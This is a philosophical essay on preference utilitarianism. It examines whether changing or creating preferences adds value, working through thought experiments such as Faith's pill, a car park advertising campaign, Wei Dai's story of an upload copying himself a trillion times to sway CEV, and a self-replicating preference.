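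A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* was less worried about an AI that persuaded people to like the world as it is. There is a long tradition of advice to enjoy life as you find it, and people are probably hard to persuade beyond a certain point. Another commenter replied that the AI would alter people physically instead.

Ann may want nobody to tamper with her ambition, and most of us would object to being plugged into the machine. Zinke replies that these higher-order preferences, which are preferences about our own preferences, don't rule the machine out, and that we should simply change them first. If we remove Ann's wish to be left alone before we touch her ambition, changing her ambition no longer violates that wish. The one exception is a preference that nobody interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. We can't remove that without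 violating it, but Zinke notes that the gains elsewhere could outweigh the loss.

This reply assumes that a preference leaves the sum once it is gone, but whether it does depends on the weighting. Suppose that on Monday Ann wants nobody to tamper with her ambition on Tuesday. If the fixed date is Monday, her wish stays in the sum even if it is removed on Monday night, and tampering on Tuesday still frustrates it. The machine therefore scores very low under single-time weighting if the date is before anyone plugs in. Under across-time weighting, Ann's wish becomes a past preference, like the one Tom's sister gave up. Even if past preferences count, decades of fulfilled preferences of maximum strength would outweigh it.

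To keep the good cases and avoid the machine, Zinke suggests adding a "Preference Principle", which says to fulfil people's actual preferences first and change them only if that is impossible, for example because they are unrealistic or contradict one another. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, but the sum of fulfilment doesn't include whether they do. Respect for autonomy draws many people to the preference view, as Fehige and Wessels observed, and this gives them a reason to want the principle, but the principle still doesn't follow from the aim of maximising fulfilment.

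The principle also permits more than it seems to. Almost every dispute over land, money or time involves people who can't all have what they want. If conflict is enough to justify changing what someone wants, then the principle allows us to do this to one of the parties in nearly any political argument, and it doesn't specify which one.

### Dorsey's pilot

The philosopher Dale Dorsey (2018) argues in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* that a preference-based theory of prudence, meaning what someone ought to do for her own sake, need not be neutral between the two methods. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, which she would pass, or she can take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. After taking the pill, she would want to be a pilot as strongly as she now wants to be an astronaut.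 Dorsey thinks choosing the pill would be a mistake.

He stipulates that the pill is certain to work, so we can't explain his verdict by saying that changing one's mind is hard or risky. Counting only the preferences Faith would have if she were rational and fully informed doesn't help either, because we can imagine that the pill changes those too.

Dorsey thinks the neutral verdict comes from assuming that the better Faith's life would be if she did something, the stronger her reason to do it. He proposes that reasons come from particular goods instead. At any time, the things that would benefit Faith are ranked by her preferences. Her ranking includes being an astronaut, but it would include being a pilot only if she took the pill. Taking the pill, he writes, "simply grants the status of good" to something (quoted in Yu 2022, *Hidden Desires*), so she has no prudential reason to take it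 or refuse it. He thinks her imprudence lies in failing to become an astronaut.

This relies on a principle from his later book, *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). A fact can't count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the act had been done. Otherwise, doing something could create the reason that justifies it.

A preference utilitarian can't adopt the argument without changing her theory. As Heathwood (2024) reports in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change …*, Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being still gets a tie. To break it, she would have to count only the preferences that people will have whatever she does. Unlike single-time weighting, this rule includes future preferences, but it excludes any that her own act would produce.

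### Cases in which the new preference seems to matter

Yu objects that we sometimes have a reason to change what we want, and Dorsey's view has trouble with three such cases. In the first, you like Japanese food and have never tried Burmese food, but if you tried it, you would love it and want it far more than you have ever wanted Japanese food. That seems to be at least some reason to try it. In the second, you want to be a violinist but have no musical talent, and you would flourish as an engineer. In the third, a man badly wants to be taller but would be much better off wanting to be the height he is.

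Heathwood tests the case of Faith by replacing the pill with further thought. Faith prefers to be an astronaut, but if she thought about it a little longer, she would come to prefer remaining a pilot. The two cases have the same structure, so if taking the pill is a mistake, thinking longer should be one too, and hardly anyone would say that. Heathwood suspects that we react to the original case partly because we dislike mind-altering drugs. Faith's long-standing desire to be an astronaut also matters, as does the fact that being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement.

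He removes all three influences in an example about a man called Riesen, who is choosing between white and grey paint for his new house. Riesen currently prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. According to Heathwood, it makes no difference which he picks. That seems right about paint. But Dorsey has a possible answer in his notes, where he doubts that a preference represents your values if you would be just as happy to swap it as to satisfy it. He also allows that total well-being might provide very weak reasons, which would be enough for a choice of paint.

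Heathwood's last case is harder to dismiss. Steven has major depression. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but Drug C would make him prefer cold weather and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Because of his depression, he doesn't care about the weather now, or about whether he will like it later. Surely he should take Drug C. Yet on Dorsey's principle, his future liking for the cold can't count in favour of the drug that would cause it.

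A defender could say that once Steven is cured, he will want to like the weather where he lives, whichever drug he took. Liking Fargo would then fulfil a wish he was going to have anyway. That may well be true of most people, but we can suppose that Steven will never have such a wish, and Drug C still looks better. Single-time weighting also fails here if it counts only preferences held on the day he chooses, since he has no preference for either drug that day and nobody else has to have one. Across-time weighting gives the right answer, for the same reason that it lets Faith take her pill.

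Heathwood also notes that one can favour Faith's becoming an astronaut without separating prudence from well-being. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick described a view on which your future good is what you would now want, all things considered, if you foresaw every consequence accurately. This amounts to weighting one person's preferences by their strength at a single time, given ideal information. On this view, Faith would be better off as an astronaut because she now wants that more. Heathwood himself accepts neutrality.

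### Hidden desires

Yu tries to explain the intuition about Faith without giving up the ordinary sum, by suggesting that readers assume she has desires the story doesn't mention. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, and doesn't want a drug to change her mind. She may also want a meaningful life, and abandoning a goal at the last minute for no reason would make her life less meaningful. Any of these desires would favour her becoming an astronaut.

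Yu gives her desire to be an astronaut a strength of 5 and adds one hidden desire, to keep that ambition, with a strength of 3. One could object that the pill might also create a "counter-desire", such as a wish to be rid of the ambition. If frustrated desires count as negative, the sums are as follows.

| | Become an astronaut | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| No counter-desire | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
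| Counter-desire of strength 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Counter-desire of strength 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

A counter-desire has to be twice as strong as the hidden desire to produce a tie, because the pill still frustrates the hidden desire, while becoming an astronaut would fulfil it. Yu accepts that Faith should then be neutral as far as self-interest goes, though she might still owe it to herself to take her commitments seriously.

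This is a plausible account of why most of us wouldn't take such a pill, but it gives less reason to refuse once we count how long desires last. Suppose Faith lives for thirty years after her choice. As an astronaut, she has fulfilled desires of total strength 8 for thirty years, which makes 240. With the pill and a counter-desire of only 3, she has fulfilled desires of 5 and 3 for thirty years, which also makes 240. Her old hidden desire lowers the second total only to the extent that past preferences count. So an agent that weights preferences across time could make the pill acceptable with a much weaker counter-desire than Yu's numbers suggest.

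### A pill that removes attachments

Faith would be equally well off either way, but *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (St. Jules, 2024) considers a pill that would make someone better off. It adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines that he is married to Sam, devoted to his friends and family, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would wipe out these attachments and leave him wanting only to learn more about the world. He would leave Sam, give up his career and live modestly, happily reading science all day.

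Without the pill, he would have a happy and fulfilling life. With it, he would be even better off by every general measure of how his life seems to him, including the overall satisfaction of his preferences. The gain would outweigh the frustration of his old preferences, and he would not be deceived about his situation. If only the overall gain matters, he should take the pill, and if he refuses, we should make him take it, side effects aside. St. Jules thinks that if he would rather keep his attachments, taking the pill could be worse for him.

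The obvious objection is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. Children ignore how they will feel later, and adults discount their future or neglect some of what they care about. St. Jules agrees, but says that these people overlook attitudes they have or will have. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the attitudes that favour it, so he isn't overlooking any of his own attitudes.

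Others might agree that the pill would be better for Arneson but hold that we may not force it on him, either because a moral rule forbids manipulating people or because violating consent tends to undermine trust and turn out badly. St. Jules thinks the practical reasons are probably good. But he finds it odd to have a rule that protects people from what would be better for them. A rule that only forbids you to manipulate others also gives you no reason to stop someone else from doing it.

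Another response is that Arneson's old and new attitudes are too different to compare. St. Jules notes that this wouldn't show that the pill is bad. Arneson writes that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. We would then have no reason to prevent the accident. St. Jules also responds to the complaint that the example is too far-fetched, answering that it may one day be possible to reprogram artificial minds in this way. St. Jules adds that the case bears on which moral views are right even if no one ever makes the pill.

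The first reply has a weakness. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the new attitudes, but if he takes it, he will lose the old ones and not want them back. St. Jules answers in a note that a second pill could restore them, and that Arneson might then judge the first pill a mistake. But Arneson would endorse whichever attitudes he had at the time, so this doesn't settle which should count. To say that the contented reader of science is worse off than he would have been, we have to give weight to preferences he used to have.

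St. Jules favours what he calls preference-affecting views, which aim to satisfy the preferences there are and give no credit for creating new ones that are satisfied. One version counts only preferences that exist now, as single-time weighting does when the chosen time is the present. Another counts only those that will exist whatever we do, as in the rule a utilitarian could take from Dorsey. St. Jules rejects both and prefers a version that also gives some weight to preferences whose existence depends on our choice. He also considers a compromise that counts new satisfaction but requires the gain to pass some threshold before it justifies replacing anything. He thinks this still imposes too much on people.

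A view that ignores choice-dependent preferences gives no reason to choose one of Steven's drugs over the other. A view that counts a new frustrated preference as bad but a new satisfied one as neutral favors Drug C, because Drug W would leave him longing for warmth in Fargo. These views differ from the plain sum on whether a new satisfied preference adds value.

### When to advertise a car park

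In the cases so far, the person changing preferences has been trying to raise someone's total. An interested party may only want to change which option has the greater total strength of preference behind it. Suppose a town has one vacant plot. Three people want a park there, each with strength 4, and two want a car park, each with strength 5. A company that builds car parks then runs an advertising campaign that really does strengthen the two people's preference for a car park, from 5 to 8 each.

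| | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Without advertising | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| After advertising | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| One period of each, added up | 24 | 26 |

Under single-time weighting, the outcome depends on whether the company advertises before the fixed date. If it does, the car park wins by 16 to 12. If it starts a day late, the sum stays at 12 to 10 and the town builds the park, however long the campaign goes on. The car park would win even if enthusiasm for it peaked on the fixed date and faded the next morning.

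Under across-time weighting, the campaign has no such deadline. If the two people's preferences have their original strengths for one period and the strengths produced by the campaign for an equally long period, the car park wins by 26 to 24. A late campaign therefore works, but only if its effects last for more than a third of the total time. The car park's average strength, which can range from 10 to 16, then exceeds the alternative's 12. If the town decides at the start and foresees the campaign, the later strengths already affect its decision, so a company that could credibly promise to advertise might not have to advertise first.

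Campaigners can manipulate moving-date weighting before every decision. A campaign just before the vote would get the car park approved. If the town reconsidered later, a rival campaign could get it dug up.

A town that simply maximised the across-time total would also have a reason to do the company's advertising for it, because running the campaign and building the car park scores 26, while building the park without the campaign scores 24. This reason disappears if we count unfulfilled preferences as negative. The park without the campaign then scores 24 − 20 = 4, and the campaign followed by the car park scores 26 − 24 = 2. But the company can still get its way by advertising on its own, after which the car park scores 2 and the park −2. The town would also still have a reason to advertise the park, since making people want what it is about to build raises the total whether or not unfulfilled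 preferences count as negative.

Ignoring preferences that the town's own act would create doesn't help either. The company runs its campaign whatever the town decides, so the increased strengths still count. Dorsey's principle can keep the person doing the sum from manipulating others, but it doesn't stop outsiders from influencing the result.

### False reports and real changes

Suppose instead that there is no campaign, and the two people each say that their preference has strength 8 when it is really 5. If the town believes them, it will build the car park. According to the theory, this is a mistake, because the real totals are still 12 to 10. The town needs better evidence, such as what each person would give up to get their way.

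Better evidence doesn't solve the problem with the advertising. Even a perfect measurement would show that the two people now want the car park at strength 8, so the theory implies that it should be built. A preference utilitarian can call a false report cheating, but it's harder for her to say what is wrong with a real change in preferences, since the people it affects do want the thing that strongly.

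### A trillion copies

A person can also give his preferences more weight by increasing the number of people who share them. Wei Dai's 2010 short story "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit" applies this to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). CEV is roughly the idea that a very powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

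In the story, set in 2045, a research institute is a week away from running CEV, giving all of humanity equal weight. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can scan brains and run them as software, though too slowly to build a competing AI. So he decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies, which would leave everyone else with less than 1 per cent of the total weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but nearly identical copies compress very well. In case identical copies don't count separately, he gives each one a unique experience before adding it to the archive.

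In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai explained that he had come to suspect that preference utilitarianism, which he regarded as the main philosophical basis of CEV, was seriously wrong. He meant the story as further evidence. One reader defended the theory's conclusion, arguing that if most conscious beings really are copies of Dr. Evil, then it really is important to give them what they want, and the problem is with the universe. If the copies are people, their preferences are as real as anyone's, so this isn't a case of false reporting.

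The trick works best against single-time weighting, because the copies have to exist only on the day of the count. Across-time weighting is more resistant if we measure duration by experienced time, as Bostrom does, because a mind stored in a compressed archive experiences nothing. If each copy has one second of experience before Dr. Evil stores it, that adds up to a trillion seconds, which eight billion people live through in about two minutes. To gain much weight, he would have to keep the copies running, and his computers in the story are slow. But if the AI can choose to run them later, its choice helps determine how much they count.

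### Three remedies

The simplest protection is to count preferences as they stood at a past date, because nobody can now change that count by advertising or by copying himself. But this works only if nobody anticipated the date. If the town always uses preferences from one year before the decision, the company will advertise a year earlier. A reader of Wei Dai's story suggested carrying out CEV in secret and announcing it afterwards, but admitted that he would be suspicious of any organisation that did so.

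It's also unclear which past date would be fair. In another comment on the story, a reader asked why, if we used the population of the year 2000, we should give extra weight to the groups that had grown most since 1900. Dr. Evil's copying differs from a high birth rate in speed and intention, but both give a group more weight by adding members. Every earlier date also follows a history of advertising, conquest and persuasion, so using one would prevent further manipulation but wouldn't undo what had already happened.

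A second remedy is to give each person the same total weight, divided among all their preferences. This limits general exaggeration, because someone who claims to want everything intensely gains nothing. It does much less against a targeted campaign. Suppose each of the five people starts with preferences of total strength 20. Before the campaign, the three park supporters each give the park 4/20 of their weight and the other two each give the car park 5/20, so the park wins by 0.6 to 0.5. The campaign raises the strength of the two car park supporters' preferences for it from 5 to 8, which raises each of their totals to 23. The car park now gets 8/23 from each of them, or about 0.7 in all, and still wins. The company only has to raise each of these two preferences above about 6.4, compared with 6 without the remedy.

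Equal weight also ignores real differences in how strongly people want things. It makes copying people more attractive too, since every copy gets a full share. Copies could instead split a single share, but they become different people as their experiences diverge, so the theory would have to specify when each qualifies for its own. Readers of the story proposed grouping similar minds together and limiting each group's influence. One of them noticed that this would also reduce the influence of an ordinary majority whose members happen to be alike.

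The third remedy is to exclude preferences with a tainted origin. In the park example, we would ignore the extra 3 that each person got from the advertising and return to 12 against 10. Zinke mentions two ways to identify such preferences. One, which she associates with Jon Elster and Luc Bovens, distinguishes preferences that people adapt deliberately from those that adapt without their noticing. The other, from Bruckner, depends on whether the person endorses the change on reflection.

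The first test doesn't fit the cases well, because Faith would take her pill deliberately, while a child whose parents nudge her towards painting may never notice. A test based on whether the method is artificial does no better. Yu observes that we don't mind coming to love classical music because friends keep playing it, but would be uneasy if a drug had the same effect. That may be true, but Steven's liking for cold weather would come entirely from a drug, and it would be cruel to disregard it once he had it.

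Reflective endorsement is more promising, because it lets Faith think for longer and would probably exclude much of the advertising's effect. But a sufficiently thorough pill would make its users endorse the result. To exclude the pill, we would have to require that the person would have endorsed the change beforehand, by the standards she had then. Her later preferences would then count only if her earlier ones supported the change, which brings back part of single-time weighting. This requirement would also exclude the change in Steven's preferences, because he was too depressed to endorse anything beforehand.

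## What happens when preferences can be created or multiply themselves?

Dr. Evil copied himself to win a count, but niplav describes a preference whose holder would want the copies for their own sake. This self-multiplying preference, or P, is a preference for as many physical instances of P as possible, so every new holder of P also wants more holders.

Some ordinary preferences come close to this. Members of a missionary movement may want as many people as possible to join, and joining may include coming to want more members. But missionaries usually also want their converts to be saved, happy or right. Someone whose only preference is P doesn't care whether the new holders are happy, or whether they are human.

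### How a preference can refer to itself

The definition of P mentions P, which looks circular. Niplav's answer is that such a preference can be written as a quine, which is a computer program that prints its own text. A program can't do this by containing a complete copy of itself in quotation marks, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Instead, it uses one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction works on. Here is an English version:

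> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line, including the instruction. A preference can use the same device:

> I want as many beings as possible to have the desire you get by writing this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "I want as many beings as possible to have the desire you get by writing this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

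Doing this produces the desire in the blockquote, so the sentence refers to its own content even though it is finite and has no name for itself.

Scoring P isn't circular either. Whether something holds P depends on how its mind is built, so we can count the holders first and then work out how far P is fulfilled. Unlike P, the preference "I want this preference to go unfulfilled" has no stable score, because it is fulfilled exactly when it isn't.

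### Nine gardens and a hundred copies

Suppose a community has 100 units of resources. Nine people each want a garden with strength 10, and each garden takes 10 units. A tenth person, Pia, holds P with strength 5. Each copy of P takes 1 unit to make. P is fulfilled in proportion to the number of copies made, and 100 copies would fulfil it completely.

If single-time weighting uses a date before anyone makes a copy, each unit spent on a garden adds 1 to the sum, and each unit spent on copies adds 5/100 = 0.05. The gardens therefore come first and use 90 units. The other 10 units go to copies, which fulfil a tenth of P, so the total is 90 + 0.5 = 90.5.

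Across-time weighting also counts the copies' own preferences once they exist. Suppose we add up satisfied preferences by strength over one period after the community has spent its resources. If it makes 100 copies and no gardens, all 101 holders of P, including Pia, have what they want, and the total is 101 × 5 = 505. If it makes nine gardens and 10 copies, the gardeners add 90 and the 11 holders, each with a tenth of what they want, add 5.5, for a total of 95.5. The first total is higher, so the nine gardeners get nothing, although each of them wants a garden twice as strongly as any holder wants copies.

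The copies still outweigh the gardens if unfulfilled preferences score −1 instead of 0. The hundred copies then score 505 − 90 = 415, while the best alternative, nine gardens and no copies, scores 90 − 5 = 85.

Pia's wish, P, adds only the last 5 points to the score. Suppose the community instead used its 100 units to make minds that each wanted, at strength 5, the number of fish in the Amazon to be even, and it already was. That would score 500, though nobody had asked for such minds. P matters mainly because Pia already has it, so the existing-preferences restriction doesn't exclude it. That restriction was meant to keep out people bred to want existence, on the grounds that nobody had their wishes yet.

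The result also depends on how many units each copy takes to make. If a copy took 10 units, as a garden does, the community could make at most 10, and copies alone would score 11 × 5 = 55. Nine gardens and one copy would score 91. A demanding standard for what counts as having a preference therefore gives some protection, since it rules out the copies that take the fewest units. But niplav doubts that we have such a standard. If behaviour is all that matters, every physical system has preferences, and anything in equilibrium seems to have its preferences satisfied, which niplav calls nonsensical. Niplav also thinks most philosophers underestimate how strange the results of very strong optimisation are. An agent told to make as many holders of P as possible would look for the smallest thing that passes the test and takes the fewest resources to make.

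### Copies under a moving date

Under moving-date weighting, it can take a few years before all the resources go to satisfying P. Suppose the gardens last one year, 100 new units arrive every year, and everyone has preferences only about the current year. In the first year there is one holder of P, so a copy adds 0.05 and a unit of garden adds 1. The community makes nine gardens and 10 copies. In the second year there are 11 holders, so a copy adds 11 × 0.05 = 0.55, and the community again makes nine gardens and 10 copies. In the third year there are 21 holders, so a copy adds 1.05, which is more than a unit of garden adds. From then on, all the resources go on copies, and nobody has a garden.

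The community never counted a preference that didn't yet exist. Each year it gave the copies only what was left after the gardens, but that was enough for the copies' preferences to outweigh the others in the third year. If the community had kept counting only the preferences that existed in the first year, it would have continued planting.

### What a fixed date leaves for the copies

A fixed date protects the gardens but little else. Suppose the community has 1,000 units and P is now fulfilled in proportion to how many of 1,000 copies are made. Single-time weighting still provides the nine gardens, which use 90 units, but the other 910 units (91 per cent) go to copies, for a total fulfilment of 90 + 4.55 = 94.55. If the community had a million units and P called for a million copies, the copies would get more than 99.99 per cent. Their share grows because each gardener wants only one garden,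 while more copies can keep adding to P's fulfilment.

A defender could say that the copies may as well have resources nobody else wants. That is fair in this example, but real people would probably care what filled the rest of the world. Suppose each gardener also has a faint wish, of strength 0.6, for the spare resources to be left alone, and this wish is fulfilled in proportion to the share of the 1,000 units left alone. Nine of these wishes add up to 5.4, which is more than Pia's 5, so the community leaves all 910 spare units alone. If each wish had strength 0.5, they would add up to only 4.5, and every spare unit would become a copy.

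The sum doesn't compromise between the two sides because each side values every unit equally, however many it already has. The side that is even slightly stronger therefore gets everything, so the future of nearly all the resources depends on whether enough people cared about them, even faintly, on the fixed date. Only single-time weighting has this defence. If the copies' own preferences counted, the hundreds of holders would outweigh the nine faint wishes.

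### Strength without a ceiling

The formula sets no upper limit on strength, so P can also win at the fixed date if it is strong enough. In the community with 100 units, each copy adds a hundredth of P's strength. Once that strength passes 100, a copy adds more than a unit of garden does, and the nine gardeners lose everything to Pia alone.

This is a version of Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, sorts these monsters by how much they gain from each additional unit of goods. A monster with large, constant gains takes everything from the start, while one with small, constant gains lets other people have something first, then takes the rest indefinitely. If the gains stop at some finite amount, the monster only gets more than others for a while, which Barta finds no more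 troubling than a tall person needing more food. At strength 5, Pia resembles the monster with small, constant gains, and above 100 she resembles the one that takes everything from the start. If the copies' preferences also count, each new copy adds more than the last because it pleases more preference holders.

Parfit replied to Nozick that the monster's quality of life would have to be millions of times as high as that of anyone we know. He thought that we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and that this casts doubt on the force of the example. Barta answers that a theory has to deal with merely possible cases, and that somebody may one day build an artificial monster.

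Parfit's reply is also less useful to a preference utilitarian, who weights people by how much they want things rather than by how good their lives are. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2006) discusses human preferences against suffering that already seem infinite, and how they could lead a utilitarian to give extra weight to preventing suffering. But if preferences could literally be infinitely strong, the sum could no longer rank outcomes. If Pia's preference were infinitely strong, one copy would give an infinite total, and so would a hundred.

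The obvious remedy is a cap on strength, which Voorhoeve's scale has built in because its spans are equal. If no single preference could exceed strength 10, a copy would add at most 0.1 at a fixed date, and Pia could never take a garden. But the theory would then ignore any real differences above the cap. A cap on each holder also doesn't limit the number of holders. The total of 505 came from preferences of strength 5, which a cap of 10 would leave unchanged.

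### Does fulfilling a new preference add value?

That total depends on giving each new copy 5 points for having a satisfied preference. The political philosopher Brian Barry proposed a slogan for people who reject this: "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires." *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) treats the slogan as one side of a basic division among theories that equate well-being with getting what you want. Proactive theories imply that acquiring a new satisfied desire benefits you, while reactive theories, which fit the slogan, imply that only the satisfaction of desires you already have, in some sense, can benefit you.

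In Parfit's example, the best known on the reactive side, someone injects you with a drug whose only effect is that you wake every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which you can satisfy at once. Parfit didn't think this would make your life better. In a milder case from Christoph Fehige, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It's hard to believe we have done her a favour. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, treats desires of this sort as a general problem for desire theories, and one that depends on how those theories add desires up.

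Dietz also mentions a more general reason for the reactive side. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so there is something wrong with changing the world to make your beliefs true. But the world is supposed to fit your desires, so making yourself want what you can already get looks like cheating.

But Dietz finds plausible cases on the proactive side too. A life in which someone cares about hardly anything seems to lack something, and if new satisfied desires add nothing, it isn't clear what. Death is a harder case for the reactive theory, which can count only the desires people already have. A newborn baby, a carefree teenager or a heartbroken lover would lose a great deal by dying, yet none of them has strong desires about the distant future. Giving someone a new desire that goes unsatisfied also seems to harm her, and if it does, there is some pressure to say that giving her a satisfied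 one benefits her.

None of these people resembles a copy of P, but an across-time sum can't count the teenager's future wishes without also counting the copies, because both are preferences that don't exist yet and that somebody could create and fulfil.

### Counting only frustration

Fehige's own view, which he calls antifrustrationism, gives no credit for creating a preference and satisfying it. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and a frustrated one makes the world worse. A new preference therefore can't in itself make the world better.

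In the community with 100 units, we then count only what people want and don't get. Nine gardens and no copies score −5, because Pia is completely frustrated. A hundred copies and no gardens score −90, because the copies are content but the gardeners aren't. Nine gardens and 10 copies score −49.5, because 11 holders of P each lack nine tenths of what they want. So the community should plant the gardens and leave the last 10 units unused. P is a preference for as many copies as possible, so each new copy adds another frustrated preference as long as some of the resources go to anything else.

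This stops P from multiplying, even with 1,000 units, unless P is strong enough from the start. If Pia's preference had strength 95, leaving her without copies would be a loss of 95, and leaving the gardeners without gardens would be a loss of 90. A hundred contented copies would add no loss, so the community should make them.

Peter Singer came to a similar view because of an objection to his claims about killing, as McMahan (2025) recounts in *Are animals*. Singer thought that preference utilitarianism explains, by appeal to a person's wish to go on living, why we may not kill her and create another person in her place. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart, reviewing Singer's *Practical Ethics*, asked why new preferences created to replace that wish couldn't outweigh it, if other people's preferences can. The community's gardeners could ask the same question about the copies.

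Singer answered with what he called the debit view, that creating an unsatisfied preference is like entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. He observed that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink. On this view, a new desire that serves none of our existing ones is unwelcome because it is a lack that somebody has to remedy.

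Fehige's and Singer's views both have a consequence that is hard to accept. As Dietz says, a perfectly satisfied life would be no better for someone than never having been born, and a life with a single unsatisfied desire would be worse. Fehige accepts this. In the example, a world with nine people who have the gardens they wanted and one disappointed Pia scores −5, while an empty world scores 0.

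Singer didn't accept it. He added a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, such as pleasure, so that there could be a reason to create people. Copies of P would then add value only if they enjoyed themselves. McMahan argues that this addition undoes the defence against Hart. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh its inevitable frustrations, then enough happiness in enough new lives can also outweigh one person's frustrated wish to go on living. To prevent that, Singer would have to say that no amount of happiness can make up for any frustrated preference, but then it would again be wrong to have children. The same argument applies to the gardeners, since a community that counted happiness on a par with preferences would have a reason to design happy copies of P. Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism.

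### Thirst, headaches and enthusiasm

McMahan thinks the debit view is right about thirst but wrong about desires in general. He uses a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Some desires, usually including the desire for water, matter only if you are going to be alive anyway. Others, which Williams calls categorical, give you a reason to go on living so that you can satisfy them, as a novelist's wish to finish her book might. We are born without categorical desires. If acquiring and satisfying them added nothing to our well-being, then on a preference theory nobody would have any well-being, only different amounts of ill-being. McMahan also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things you want is an indispensable part of happiness, which is hard to reconcile with treating every unsatisfied desire as a lack.

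A defender of the debit view might say that people have a general desire to form new desires and fulfil them, so doing this satisfies a desire they already have. McMahan replies that this general desire would make no sense if the debit view were true, because people would have no reason to want new desires that might go unsatisfied and would do no good if satisfied.

Bykvist offers a less drastic way to avoid counting some satisfied preferences as good for you. If getting whatever you prefer were good for you, an afternoon without a headache would contain something positively good, and you could improve your life by creating and satisfying more wishes of this kind. Bykvist merely disfavours headaches, so he proposes that only things you favour are good for you. To favour something is to be positively oriented towards it in your actions, emotions, feelings or judgements, for example by being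 motivated to bring it about or being glad when you think it has happened.

Bykvist's view explains Singer's example without accepting his conclusion. Most people are neutral about not being thirsty, so there is no point in becoming thirsty in order to drink. But they may favour growing roses, and if they do, a garden is a positive good for them. The view also avoids Fehige's pessimism, since it counts a life full of favoured things as better than no life at all.

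It doesn't stop P, though. If Pia and her copies merely disfavoured a shortage of copies and were neutral about an abundance, fulfilling P would add nothing positive, as with the headache. But a holder of P could just as well be enthusiastic about every new copy, and an agent with a reason to create satisfied preferences would create holders of that kind. We could make this harder by requiring that a being be able to feel glad about something in order to favour it. That would probably rule out the copies that are easiest to make, which might otherwise qualify merely by being disposed to bring about more copies. But it would also bring felt experience back into a theory whose adherents had wanted to do without it.

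### Neutral about new preferences

Preference-affecting views follow Barry's slogan, but unlike antifrustrationism, they can count the fulfilment of existing preferences as a positive good. Under the version that counts only present preferences, the community gets nine gardens, and whatever is left goes to copying.

Dietz points out a problem with ignoring future preferences. Suppose someone is about to hypnotise a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. You can't prevent this, but you can order the book so that it arrives when she wants it. Surely that benefits her, although she doesn't want it yet. The hypnotist would also benefit her by buying her the book once she wants it, even if the hypnosis itself did her no good.

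One could reply that only actual preferences count, meaning those that people have or will have in the world as it turns out. Barry wrote of satisfying "the wants that I actually have". In the case of P, this gives the community no guidance, because either choice would be right if the community made it. If it makes 100 copies, that scores 505 by the preferences of the 101 actual holders and the gardeners, while nine gardens with 10 copies would have scored 90 + 50.5 = 140.5. If it plants the gardens and makes 10 copies, that scores 95.5 by the preferences of the 11 holders there are then, while 100 copies would have scored 55. The view also implies, as Dietz reports from Eden Lin, that someone could have been well off in a world where every desire she had there was frustrated, as long as that world satisfied her actual desires.

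Dietz therefore constructs a version that depends on who is judging and when. A desire counts from your perspective only if its existence doesn't depend on what you do now. The hypnotist can't count the woman's desire for the book while deciding whether to hypnotise her, but a bystander can, and so can the hypnotist afterwards.

Applied to a single decision, this rule excludes the copies' preferences, because whether the copies exist depends on what the community does. The total is 90.5, as before. But by next year the copies will exist whatever the community does, so their preferences will count, and the result is the same three-year decline as with the moving date. The rule also doesn't protect against outsiders, as in the car park campaign, because copies made by a neighbour would count in full.

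Dietz thinks the rule has serious problems apart from P. How well someone's life goes would depend on who was assessing it, and when. The hypnotised woman, who can't prevent the hypnosis, would have to regard her new satisfied desire as a benefit, while the hypnotist would have to deny that it was one. Singer rejected a related rule about individuals, that a utilitarian should consider only those who will exist whatever she does. That rule would give her no reason against creating someone whose every desire would be frustrated.

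### Counting new frustration but not new fulfilment

The natural fix is the asymmetric rule that led to the right drug for Steven, which counts new preferences only if they are frustrated but gives existing ones their full positive value. *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to treat new preferences this way: interests give us reasons to satisfy them, but no reason to create them. Similarly, you should keep the promises you have made, but that is no reason to make more promises just so you can keep them.

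The following table compares the scores for the community with 100 units. In the last row, each new copy counts only for the part of its preference that goes unfulfilled.

| | Nine gardens, no copies | Nine gardens, 10 copies | 100 copies, no gardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the fixed date | 90 | 90.5 | 5 |
| All preferences, including the copies' | 90 | 95.5 | 505 |
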